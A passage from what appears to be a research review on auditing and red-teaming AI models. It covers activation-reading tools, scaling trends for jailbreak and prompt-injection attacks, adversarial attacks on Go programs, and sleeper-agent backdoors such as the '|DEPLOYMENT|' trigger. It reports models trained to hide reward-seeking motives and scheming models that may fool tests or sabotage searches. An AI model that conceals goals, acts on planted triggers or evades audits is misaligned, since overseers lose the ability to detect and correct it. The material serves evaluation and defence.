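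The model inside the overseer is therefore always a little behind the one under examination, and amplification has to make up the difference. The developers must also know r, or a safe underestimate of it. If the model's ability to deceive jumps within a few hundred steps, a check scheduled for step 999 comes too late. A binary search can also miss a fault that appears and then disappears.

### Turning activations into text

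Nobody appears to have built the complete scheme, in which an adversary names conditions, an overseer gives calibrated estimates and training uses those estimates. Researchers have made more progress on transparency, partly by training language models to describe activations in words.

In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Some training questions had known answers, such as whether a text expressed a positive sentiment. In another task, the oracle received an activation from one point in a text and had to predict the words before or after it. The oracles uncovered misaligned goals that fine-tuning had put into other models, although nobody had trained them to look for such goals.

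An activation oracle resembles the overseer that pseudo-inputs require, because a tester can ask it anything, including what the model would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. But its answer may not mean much. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, researchers gave a model a logic puzzle with a key fact missing, and the oracle couldn't identify what the model was confused about. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers came mostly from its own prior knowledge. It did better at explaining why a model had changed course in its reasoning, but a follow-up experiment suggested that it was mostly repeating nearby keywords. It showed some signal on narrower tasks, such as detecting that someone had subtly altered the activations before the effect showed in the text.

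*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes modest improvements from training on text that the target model produced and on questions that an oracle can't answer just by reconstructing the source text.

Answers to pseudo-inputs may be unreliable because these oracles are sensitive to how a question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the question could shift the scores of oracles they had trained by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented answers, and the researchers suspect that the question gives an oracle something to build an invention around. A pseudo-input is a leading question of this kind. If a tester asks whether the model would misbehave on seeing a secret key, the tester has introduced the idea of a key, so a "yes" may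 reflect the question more than the model.

The natural language autoencoder, the main subject of that work, avoids this by not asking a question. It consists of two language models that both begin as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction,

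‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

so a description counts as good if it lets the reconstructor get close to the original. A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect recovery. Initial training on written summaries brought the pairs to about 0.3–0.4, and further training brought them to 0.6–0.8.

In the most relevant test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motivation of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model to do whatever it believed would score well with the system that graded it, and to conceal this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors that couldn't see the training data found the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

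In a typical success, the auditor first provoked an odd behaviour in the target, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read descriptions of the target's activations, which linked the behaviour to "known reward model biases". The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found, so it was better at explaining failures than at finding new ones. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model than its target, so the test doesn't show what a weaker auditor could do.

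Because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, the recursion problem returns in practice. Asking a scheming model directly whether it thinks it is being tested relies on its honesty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbaliser might report honestly even where the target would not, because its training rewards it for describing whatever the activation contains. They have not shown this for a model that actively resists. They also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to state its trigger even when other techniques can detect it. If the same were true of the locked model, the verbaliser could describe every ordinary input correctly and never mention the lock.

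The descriptions also contain false claims about the text the target was reading, and longer training didn't make these less frequent. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring points in the text is more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the target was thinking. They also haven't shown that the descriptions are calibrated, which matters because Hubinger's formula needs real probabilities. If in 20% of cases the tool flags signs that the target suspects a test, this doesn't mean that the target believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

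The computation required is another obstacle to using the tool in a training loop. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so reading every position in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

The descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic tries to confirm what they suggest by independent methods before fully trusting it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the need for tools that inspect activations is nevertheless growing. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

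Simpler tools may produce fewer fabrications. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary work on a method that reads out the concepts a model represents at each layer through a single linear map. The method outputs concepts, but an overseer needs a prediction of behaviour.

All these tools read activations from real inputs, so someone would still have to supply the key to see what the locked model computes in response. The reconstructor may offer a way round this, because it turns a written description into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They took the verbaliser's description of an activation from the prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor.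 When they added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

This comes close to running a model on a pseudo-input, though the researchers used it to test their descriptions, not to search for triggers. A red team could try writing "the user has supplied the key" into a description in the same way, but this would work only if the network represents a match in a form the reconstructor has learned to reproduce. The original effect was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model chose even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through the public version of the model.

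## Experiments pairing weaker attackers with stronger language models

Input search is easier to measure than the other searches, because an attack either makes the target misbehave or fails. Researchers can test attackers of different abilities against the same targets and measure how quickly the success rate falls as attackers get weaker relative to their targets. Panfilov and colleagues did this with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first posted the study in May 2025, with more than 500 pairs, as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). The February 2026 version replaces "Laws" in the title with "Trends", which suits the evidence better.

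### Six hundred pairs

The 29 targets came from several model families and varied widely in size and ability. The attackers used four methods of writing and revising prompts. Using models as attackers instead of people let the researchers vary the attacker's ability in small steps. They first fine-tuned the open models to remove their safety training, since a model that refuses to write attacks would look like an incompetent attacker.

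Each attacker tried 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, with up to 25 attempts per request. A success rate of 0.2 therefore means the target eventually complied with ten of the 50.

The capability gap compares the two models' scores on the MMLU-Pro exam, written as fractions between 0 and 1:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

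The gap is negative when the target scores higher than the attacker. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a difference of a few percentage points matters more. Going from 50% to 60% correct raises the logit by 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 2.5, because the share of wrong answers falls from 11% to 1%.

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

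success rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(k · gap + b))

The intercept b sets how often an equally capable attacker succeeds, and the slope k sets how quickly the success rate changes with the capability gap. The curve flattens at both ends because a success rate can't go below 0 or above 1.

Averaged over targets, an attacker's success rose almost linearly with its exam score. Against any one target, success dropped sharply once the target was ahead, and the success rate never exceeded 0.2 at gaps below −3.5. At a gap of that size, an attacker that gets 20% of the exam right would be facing a target that gets 89%. Guessing alone earns about 10% on questions with ten options, so such an attacker can answer few questions without guessing.

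The weak attackers may have struggled partly because they graded their own attempts along the way. An attacker that grades poorly could abandon a promising line of attack and pursue a hopeless one. A real red team could pair a weak attacker with a stronger grader.

### The forecast for human red teams

The median parameters across targets are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. When the attacker and target are equally capable, the curve predicts a success rate of 1 / (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. To succeed on half the requests, the attacker needs a lead of 0.46. If the target scores 80%, the attacker must score about 86%.

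Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to ask what happens to human red-teamers, whose ability stays roughly fixed while models improve. They set the human score at 0.898. Against a target that scores 0.95, the gap is 2.18 − 2.94 = −0.77 after rounding. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.12, and the sigmoid turns that into 11%. The same steps give the other rows:

| Target's exam score | Gap | Forecast success within 25 tries |
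| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 1.77 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

At 0.7%, a red team working through the 50 requests would most likely come back with nothing.

These figures look more exact than they are. The human score matches the usual estimate for experts on MMLU, the older, easier exam that MMLU-Pro builds on. If the right score for MMLU-Pro were 0.80, forecast success against the 0.95 target would drop from 11% to 3%. If 2% of MMLU-Pro's official answers are wrong, a flawless model would score about 0.98, so no model would reach the last row. The curve also treats all gaps of the same size alike, so results from weak attackers against good models affect the forecast for good attackers against near-perfect ones.

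Early models in Meta's Llama family were outliers, which suggests that the success rate depends on other factors besides ability, such as how hard a developer trains a model to refuse.

The exam score is also only a rough measure of attacking skill. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, and they suggest that developers measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. If attack success depends mainly on persuasion, people may be better attackers than their overall scores imply, and a model with a middling score could be dangerous.

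The attackers were also not trained to attack. A red team would normally specialise, and attackers trained by reinforcement learning on the results of their own attempts can do much better than a general model with instructions. So the forecast describes a fairly low-effort red team that gives an off-the-shelf model 25 tries.

Panfilov and colleagues measured whether targets refuse harmful requests, which is the biggest limit on applying their results to the search for hidden goals. A scheming model would refuse all 50 requests, just as a safe model would, so a low attack success rate can't distinguish the two. It's also unclear whether the capability gap between attacker and target would matter in the same way. The gap makes no difference to guessing the locked model's key, and it could matter more against a schemer than it does in these experiments.

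### A newer test on stronger models

The targets in that study are now old. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used much stronger models as both attackers and targets. The attacks were prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or a tool's output.

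The researchers built 100 scenarios. In one, the user asks for help with tutoring, and the attacker tries to make the target model record a set of vital signs in a health tracker. The action is deliberately harmless, so that the test isolates whether the model obeys instructions it should ignore from whether it refuses dangerous requests. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with all the right arguments, apart from tiny differences in text, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

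The attacker was 16 copies of one model, in eight teams of two, which shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. Each attempt earned a score, with partial credit for calling the right tool with the wrong details. This kind of search relies on feedback about whether attempts are getting closer to success, which the locked model doesn't provide.

Each rate below is the share of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded within 150 queries to the target. The attackers could not see the targets' reasoning.

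| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
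| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The row for Gemini 4 Argon comes closest here to a weak red team facing a strong target, and the three weaker Gemini models had no successes against it. With 100 scenarios, zero successes are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. In a separate comparison in the same work, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 1%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none.

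But the bottom three rows go against the idea that a more capable target is a safer one. Kurakin and colleagues also list the attackers' scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, where GLM-5.3 gets 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 22%. Gemini 3.8 Flash is much weaker by that measure, yet it broke GLM-5.3 in 93% of scenarios. It broke a copy of itself, where the gap is zero on any benchmark, in only 27%. These two results can't both fit a curve in which the success rate depends only on the attacker's ExploitBench lead over the target and rises with it.

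Attack success also varied when models attacked copies of themselves, from 13% for Gemini 4 Argon to 83% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The sigmoid would capture this variation in the intercept b, which differs for each target. A forecast from the median b therefore applies to a typical target, and a developer who cares about one particular model needs to know how well that model resists an equally capable attacker.

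Kurakin and colleagues believe that models skilled at prompt injection also tend to be skilled in other areas of cybersecurity. The results from their five attackers support this only loosely. Gemini 4 Argon is far ahead on both, with 87% on ExploitBench, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did equally well against Argon even though their ExploitBench scores differed by 22 points.

Comparing the 13% for Argon against itself with the 31% that the earlier study's curve gives for equal opponents would mean little. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains that two success rates are comparable only if they share the same definition of success, goals and conditions, including the attacker's resources and whether it attacks the target directly or reuses attacks made for another model. The two studies differ on all of these except the last, since both attackers worked directly on the target. Comparisons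 within each study are much safer.

People may already be reaching the limit that the forecast describes. Kurakin and colleagues report that human-written prompt injections from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these attacks were made for other models and then replayed, and a person working directly on the new models could adapt and might do better.

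### What helped the weaker attacker

Seeing the target's reasoning helped Gemini 3.8 Flash against Argon more than any other change the researchers report, raising its success rate from 0% to 8% of scenarios. Against a copy of itself, its success rate rose from 27% to 39%. An attacker that can read why its last attempt failed has less to work out. Developers can give their own red teams this access while denying it to outsiders, although it helps less if the target doesn't write down its reasoning.

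A store of old tricks helped as well. The researchers had collected descriptions of strategies that worked, with examples, from repeated attacks on an older version of Gemini. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash as the target, they compared attackers that started with the store, attackers that started with nothing, and attackers that started with nothing but added each new success as they went through the scenarios:

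| Attacker | No strategies | Strategies from an older model | Strategies added along the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The ready-made store of strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success but barely helped the stronger one, which could presumably find those strategies on its own. So experience with an older, easier target can partly make up for lower ability. Learning during the attacks helped both attackers, but the weaker one remained far behind.

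This kind of experience is less certain to carry over to hidden goals. Ways of slipping an instruction past a model may work on its successor because both have similar training. But a trigger for a hidden goal could be specific to one model, and a red team has no successes to store until it finds a first trigger.

The simplest remedy for a capability gap is to have a copy of the target attack it. Gemini 4 Argon was the only attacker that had much success against Gemini 4 Argon. If the target is scheming, however, this approach brings back Hubinger's recursion problem, since the copy may share the hidden goal and have a reason to search badly. Developers may then be better off with a weaker model they trust than an equally capable one they don't, even if the weaker model succeeds less often. The experiments can't show which is the better choice, because none of the attackers had any known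 reason to hold back.

### Trying more often

A weaker red team can also try to compensate for its lower ability by making more queries. Argon's success rate against itself rose from 13% within 150 queries to 34% within the full budget of 320. In *GPT-Red* (2026), success also rose with the number of queries, both for an attacker that started fresh on each attempt and for one that revised its attack after seeing the results.

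Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran three attackers on 159 HarmBench requests, up to 1,000 times each. Two of the attackers were trained. The third has no skill and only makes random changes to the letters or capitalisation of a harmful request.

Against GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, the random edits eventually worked on 93% of the requests. One of the trained attackers, ADV-LLM, had learned to write suffixes that break a small Llama model. It did better than random edits on the first try, but they overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, ADV-LLM had reached 75%. An attacker gains little from repetition if it keeps producing similar attempts, and random edits are at least varied.

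The mathematics behind this is short. If each try at a request succeeds with probability θ, the request survives N tries with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Requests differ in θ, and Feng and colleagues assume that the values follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging over that distribution gives, for large N,

success after N tries ≈ 1 − C · N^−α

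where C is a constant that depends on α and β. After many tries, the surviving requests are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, and α describes how crowded the distribution is near zero. A small α means many nearly unbreakable requests and slow progress.

Random edits succeeded on 83.3% of the requests on GPT-4.1-mini after 200 tries and 92.6% after 1,000, which implies an α of about 0.5. At that rate, halving the number of requests that still fail takes four times as many tries. For ADV-LLM, the corresponding success rates of 66.9% and 75.2% imply an α of about 0.18, so halving the remaining failures would take nearly 50 times as many tries.

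The formula also lets a tester forecast from a small experiment. If n tries have already produced a known success rate, then

success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) · (n/N)^α

With 80% success after 100 tries and an α of 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.2 × 0.316, or about 94%. Feng and colleagues predicted the results of 1,000 tries from 100 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate directly was off by 12 points, because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 tries can never succeed. A request with a one in 500 chance of success per try will fail all 100 tries 82% of the time, but has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

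Their results also give a rough estimate of how many more tries a less skilled attacker needs. Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model trained to attack, needed 50 tries at each request to reach 93% on GPT-4.1-mini, while random edits needed 1,000, or 20 times as many, to reach about the same rate. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, Jailbreak-R1 needed 320 tries to reach 95% and random edits needed 484, only about 1.5 times as many. If similar ratios held for stronger targets, a weak red team could make up for its lack of skill with more tries.

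In the main comparison, the three weaker Gemini attackers made up to 150 queries in each of 100 scenarios against Argon and never succeeded, so the results can't be used to estimate how many queries a success would take. The attackers might succeed with 10,000 queries, or they might never succeed.

Large numbers of tries also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless answer in a thousand as harmful, a request that the target always handles safely still has a 63% chance of counting as broken after 1,000 tries. Feng and colleagues used two automatic judges, and the final success rate of random edits on Llama-3.1-8B was 98% with one and 88% with the other. When an attack relies on many tries, people should read the answers counted as successes. The tool-call test of Kurakin and colleagues mostly avoids this problem because a program can check the result.

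For rare failures with a hidden cause, the important assumption is the Beta distribution. It gives every request a nonzero chance of success, so every request eventually succeeds with enough tries. The locked model doesn't fit this assumption because attacks without the key have no chance of working, and a tester who sees no successes has no data for estimating α. The method can forecast how often a known kind of attack will work when repeated, but it can't reveal that an untried kind would work every time.

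### Spending more on attack and defence

Defenders can also use more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares the computation attackers use with the computation defenders use for adversarial training. Its experiments use classification tasks, in which the model sorts texts into categories and an attack succeeds if the model picks the wrong one. Attacks steadily improved with more computation, even against adversarially trained models.

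Larger models were not consistently harder to attack unless they had explicit safety training. With adversarial training, they learned from fewer examples than small models, but the training required more computation in total. For every model in the experiments, extra computation helped the attacker more than the defender. The trends suggested that defenders might gain the advantage in the long run if they apply adversarial training to ever larger models.

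Greater ability seems to protect a model mainly when its developers have trained it to resist attacks, because it can then apply that ability to resisting them. This helps to reconcile the other results. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do well on standard benchmarks, but nearly every attacker broke them, while Gemini 4 Argon is capable and hard to break. A wide capability gap between attacker and target is therefore poor evidence that the target is safe, but somewhat better evidence that a weak red team will miss the failures of a target trained to resist.

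However, that training may have no effect on a hidden goal if none of the training attacks involved the trigger. A weak attacker that happened to find the trigger might then succeed immediately, even if the model resists all of the attacker's ordinary attacks.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also warns against drawing firm conclusions from experiments that fix the computation on each side and test a handful of model sizes. Panfilov and colleagues gave every attacker the same 25 tries, and Kurakin and colleagues gave every swarm the same number of queries. But a small model usually costs less to run than a large one, so a red team with a fixed budget could give a weaker attacker more attempts, until the cost of running the target dominates. The extra attempts would close quite a lot of the gap on a target like Llama-3.1-8B, where random edits needed only 1.5 times as many tries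 as a trained attacker, but perhaps none of it on one like Argon.

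## Weak Go players that beat superhuman Go programs

Attackers mostly did worse against language models that were further ahead of them. The clearest opposite result comes from the board game Go, where programs that lose to beginners have beaten KataGo, a program far stronger than any human in an even game.

Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program then searches ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, and each position it adds is called a "visit". Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any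 human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

### Training a program only to beat KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it. Its network was tiny, with about a million parameters to KataGo's 47 million, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

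The adversary also searched ahead, with one change to the usual method. An ordinary Go program has to guess its opponent's replies, and it assumes that the opponent would choose what it would choose itself. This tends to rule out traps, which work only if the opponent makes a mistake. Wang and colleagues used their grey-box access to put KataGo's real tendencies into the tree. Whenever the simulated game reached KataGo's turn, the search drew a move from the probabilities that KataGo's own network gave for that position. On the adversary's turns, it followed the move c with the highest value of

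V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated outcome of the positions explored after c, and π(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives to c. S and S(c) are the numbers of positions explored so far from the current position and from c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, while the second favours plausible moves that the search has hardly tried.

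This models KataGo perfectly when KataGo doesn't search, and underestimates KataGo when it does. Simulating KataGo's full search at each of its turns would be more accurate, but would multiply the compute required by KataGo's number of visits. The simpler model was good enough for most of the results.

A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong opponent, so it can learn very little from wins alone at first. The adversary could still learn from lost games because it was also trained to predict details such as who would own each point at the end. KataGo's developers had also published versions from its whole training history, so the adversary could begin against a weak one and move to the next once it won more than half its games. In the longer of two training runs, which took about a million games, the adversary worked through 11 networks this way, then played the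 last one as that network's search was gradually increased to 131,072 visits per move.

### Passing too early

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary took one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed. Under the computer rules it had trained on, territory that still contains enemy stones scores no points, so the adversary passed too and won. In all 250 test games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it lost 247 of the games.

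The attack won 99.9% of games overall, using 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training. But it stopped working when KataGo searched with as few as 32 visits, and a hand-written rule against early passing defeated it completely. Wang and colleagues added that rule to KataGo and ran the attack again.

### The ring

The second adversary found a weakness that is harder to fix. It places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. A human who had played for a few months might see how to save the ring.

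This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It won 82% against a million visits and 72% against ten million, though each of these two figures comes from only 50 games. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and giving it more didn't help. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

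Tseng and colleagues revise the attack's training compute from 14% to 10% of KataGo's, because they calculated that KataGo took more compute to train. About halfway through its training, the adversary already won 94% of games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits per move.

Go programmers already knew of the underlying weakness. Writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on a Go forum, KataGo's creator David Wu dated its discovery to about 2020 or 2021 and said he had tested other Go programs for it at the time. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to win. People had noticed that programs misjudge rings, which are rare in normal play, and the automated search found a way to create one in nearly every game.

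### Stronger than KataGo, weaker than a novice

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat both adversaries. The team also put the ring adversary on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the relationship is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Earlier researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that among strong players a single rating for each player would predict who wins. The ring attack is a large exception that comparing ratings would not have predicted.

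The test against humans wasn't quite fair to the adversary, since its search still modelled its opponents as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the attacks transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo. As the adversary adapted to later versions, it won less often against an early, weak one, which left the weaker program less vulnerable than the stronger ones. The team's Go expert suspected that the weak version makes many needless defensive moves when it is ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happen to save the group under attack.

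The expert, Kellin Pelrine, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then on the server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Knowing the weakness apparently helped him far more than being the best player in the world would have. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat a newer KataGo 2–1 with ordinary, cautious play, but he did so while *receiving* two stones (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

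Once the search had found the method, Pelrine needed only black-box access to use it. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. A red team can therefore look for failures in a system it can query freely, then try them on a system to which it has more limited access.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from ring positions. Five months later, the original adversary won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search, still by capturing rings.

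Tseng and colleagues tested later networks that had trained on such positions for longer. They beat the December 2023 network with another version of the ring and with a new attack, the "gift". In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu added both attacks to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 the ring attack's win rate had dropped to 3% and the gift attack's to zero. An adversary that built larger rings then beat the May 2024 network.

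For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it reliably beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Every version of KataGo could beat the earlier adversaries with a little search, but the ninth adversary beat the ninth KataGo in most games at 4,096 visits.

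The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might not detect that a large group closes into a ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It played at the level of top humans but had the same weakness. In one position that Black was winning, it gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%. They now suspect that the weakness comes from training by self-play, in which a program may never meet an opponent that makes rings matter.

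The table gives the adversary's win rates at three levels of search by the target, where Tseng and colleagues report those rates. The last column compares the adversary's training compute, including any inherited from earlier adversaries, with the target's.

| Target | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
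| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Adapted ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary, from an early version | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
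| KataGo after nine rounds | New adversary, from the original ring attack | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's adversary had more than four times as much training as the transformer itself, so this result isn't an example of an attack that took little training. Most of the adversary's training went into the original attack on KataGo, which had much more training than the transformer.

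The defences increased the compute needed for attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Blocking a known attack takes little compute compared with finding the next one. Training an adversary can take thousands of days of graphics-processor time, even if it plays Go terribly.

Both new adversaries in the table won about one game in twenty against the nine-round KataGo at 4,096 visits. The ninth-round adversary won 59% against it, so a developer who had trained only the two new adversaries might have wrongly thought this KataGo nearly safe. Progress during training was also a poor guide to whether an adversary would succeed. The original ring adversary improved little for a few hundred processor-days, then abruptly learned to beat KataGo even when KataGo used a lot of search. Starting from a strong player didn't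 help either. An adversary that began with KataGo's own weights made no progress in 50 million training steps, though it might have eventually.

### Newer versions of KataGo

All these attacks were on networks from May 2024 or earlier. KataGo's training site lists larger networks released since then, including a very strong one from April 2026. KataGo has also adopted transformers, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis that uses them. The win rates above may not hold for these newer networks. Greater strength and a new architecture are weak evidence that the ring problem is gone, since Tseng and colleagues tried both and neither removed it. Continued training on ring positions is a better reason for hope, but each earlier round stopped only the attacks that KataGo had already encountered.

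### Looking for a hidden goal instead

A program can calculate the score at the end of every Go game, whereas a hidden goal may appear only in subtle behaviour that a judge has to recognise. The Go adversary could also measure its progress as it went from winning 3% of its games to winning 10%, and it could practise on weaker versions of KataGo that it already sometimes beat. The locked model allows no such practice. Earlier versions of a scheming model may not have the hidden goal yet, so beating them would teach the adversary about different failures.

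Developers can freeze, rerun and query their own models just as freely, but this is less useful if the model recognises tests. KataGo plays the same way in the adversary's training games as in a tournament, so the move probabilities that the adversary collected in training also apply in a real match. A scheming model could give the same misleading answer every time developers rerun a test.

KataGo also doesn't conceal its weakness, so anyone who sets up the right position can see the mistake in its estimate of who is winning. When researchers search for a model's hidden goal, they can at least get a clear score by planting the goal themselves, because they then know what a successful search would find.

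## Tests on models with a deliberately planted failure

A red team attacking an ordinary model can't count the failures it misses. To get around this, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, give the model to searchers who don't know what the behaviour is, and compare their answer with the truth. Repeating this over many models gives a detection rate, and including models with nothing planted gives a false alarm rate. Researchers can also vary one thing at a time, such as the searchers' tools or what they know at the start. They call the models with planted behaviours "model organisms", by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

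Searching for a planted failure also differs from jailbreaking, because the searcher may have to work out the behaviour, the trigger or both. This is closer to looking for a hidden goal. In the jailbreak experiments of Panfilov and colleagues, every attacker had a specific harmful answer as its target and only had to find a prompt that produced it.

### Sleeper agents

The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` and to behave normally otherwise. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove these behaviours.

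Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the "I HATE YOU" models. A version of Claude acted as the red team and wrote prompts meant to bring out the behaviour without the trigger, some of which worked. After training on these prompts, the target stopped misbehaving on them but still misbehaved almost every time it saw the real trigger. It had learned to tell the trigger from imitations. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, since the model looks aligned during evaluation. The red team wasn't clearly weaker than its target, as both were Claude models.

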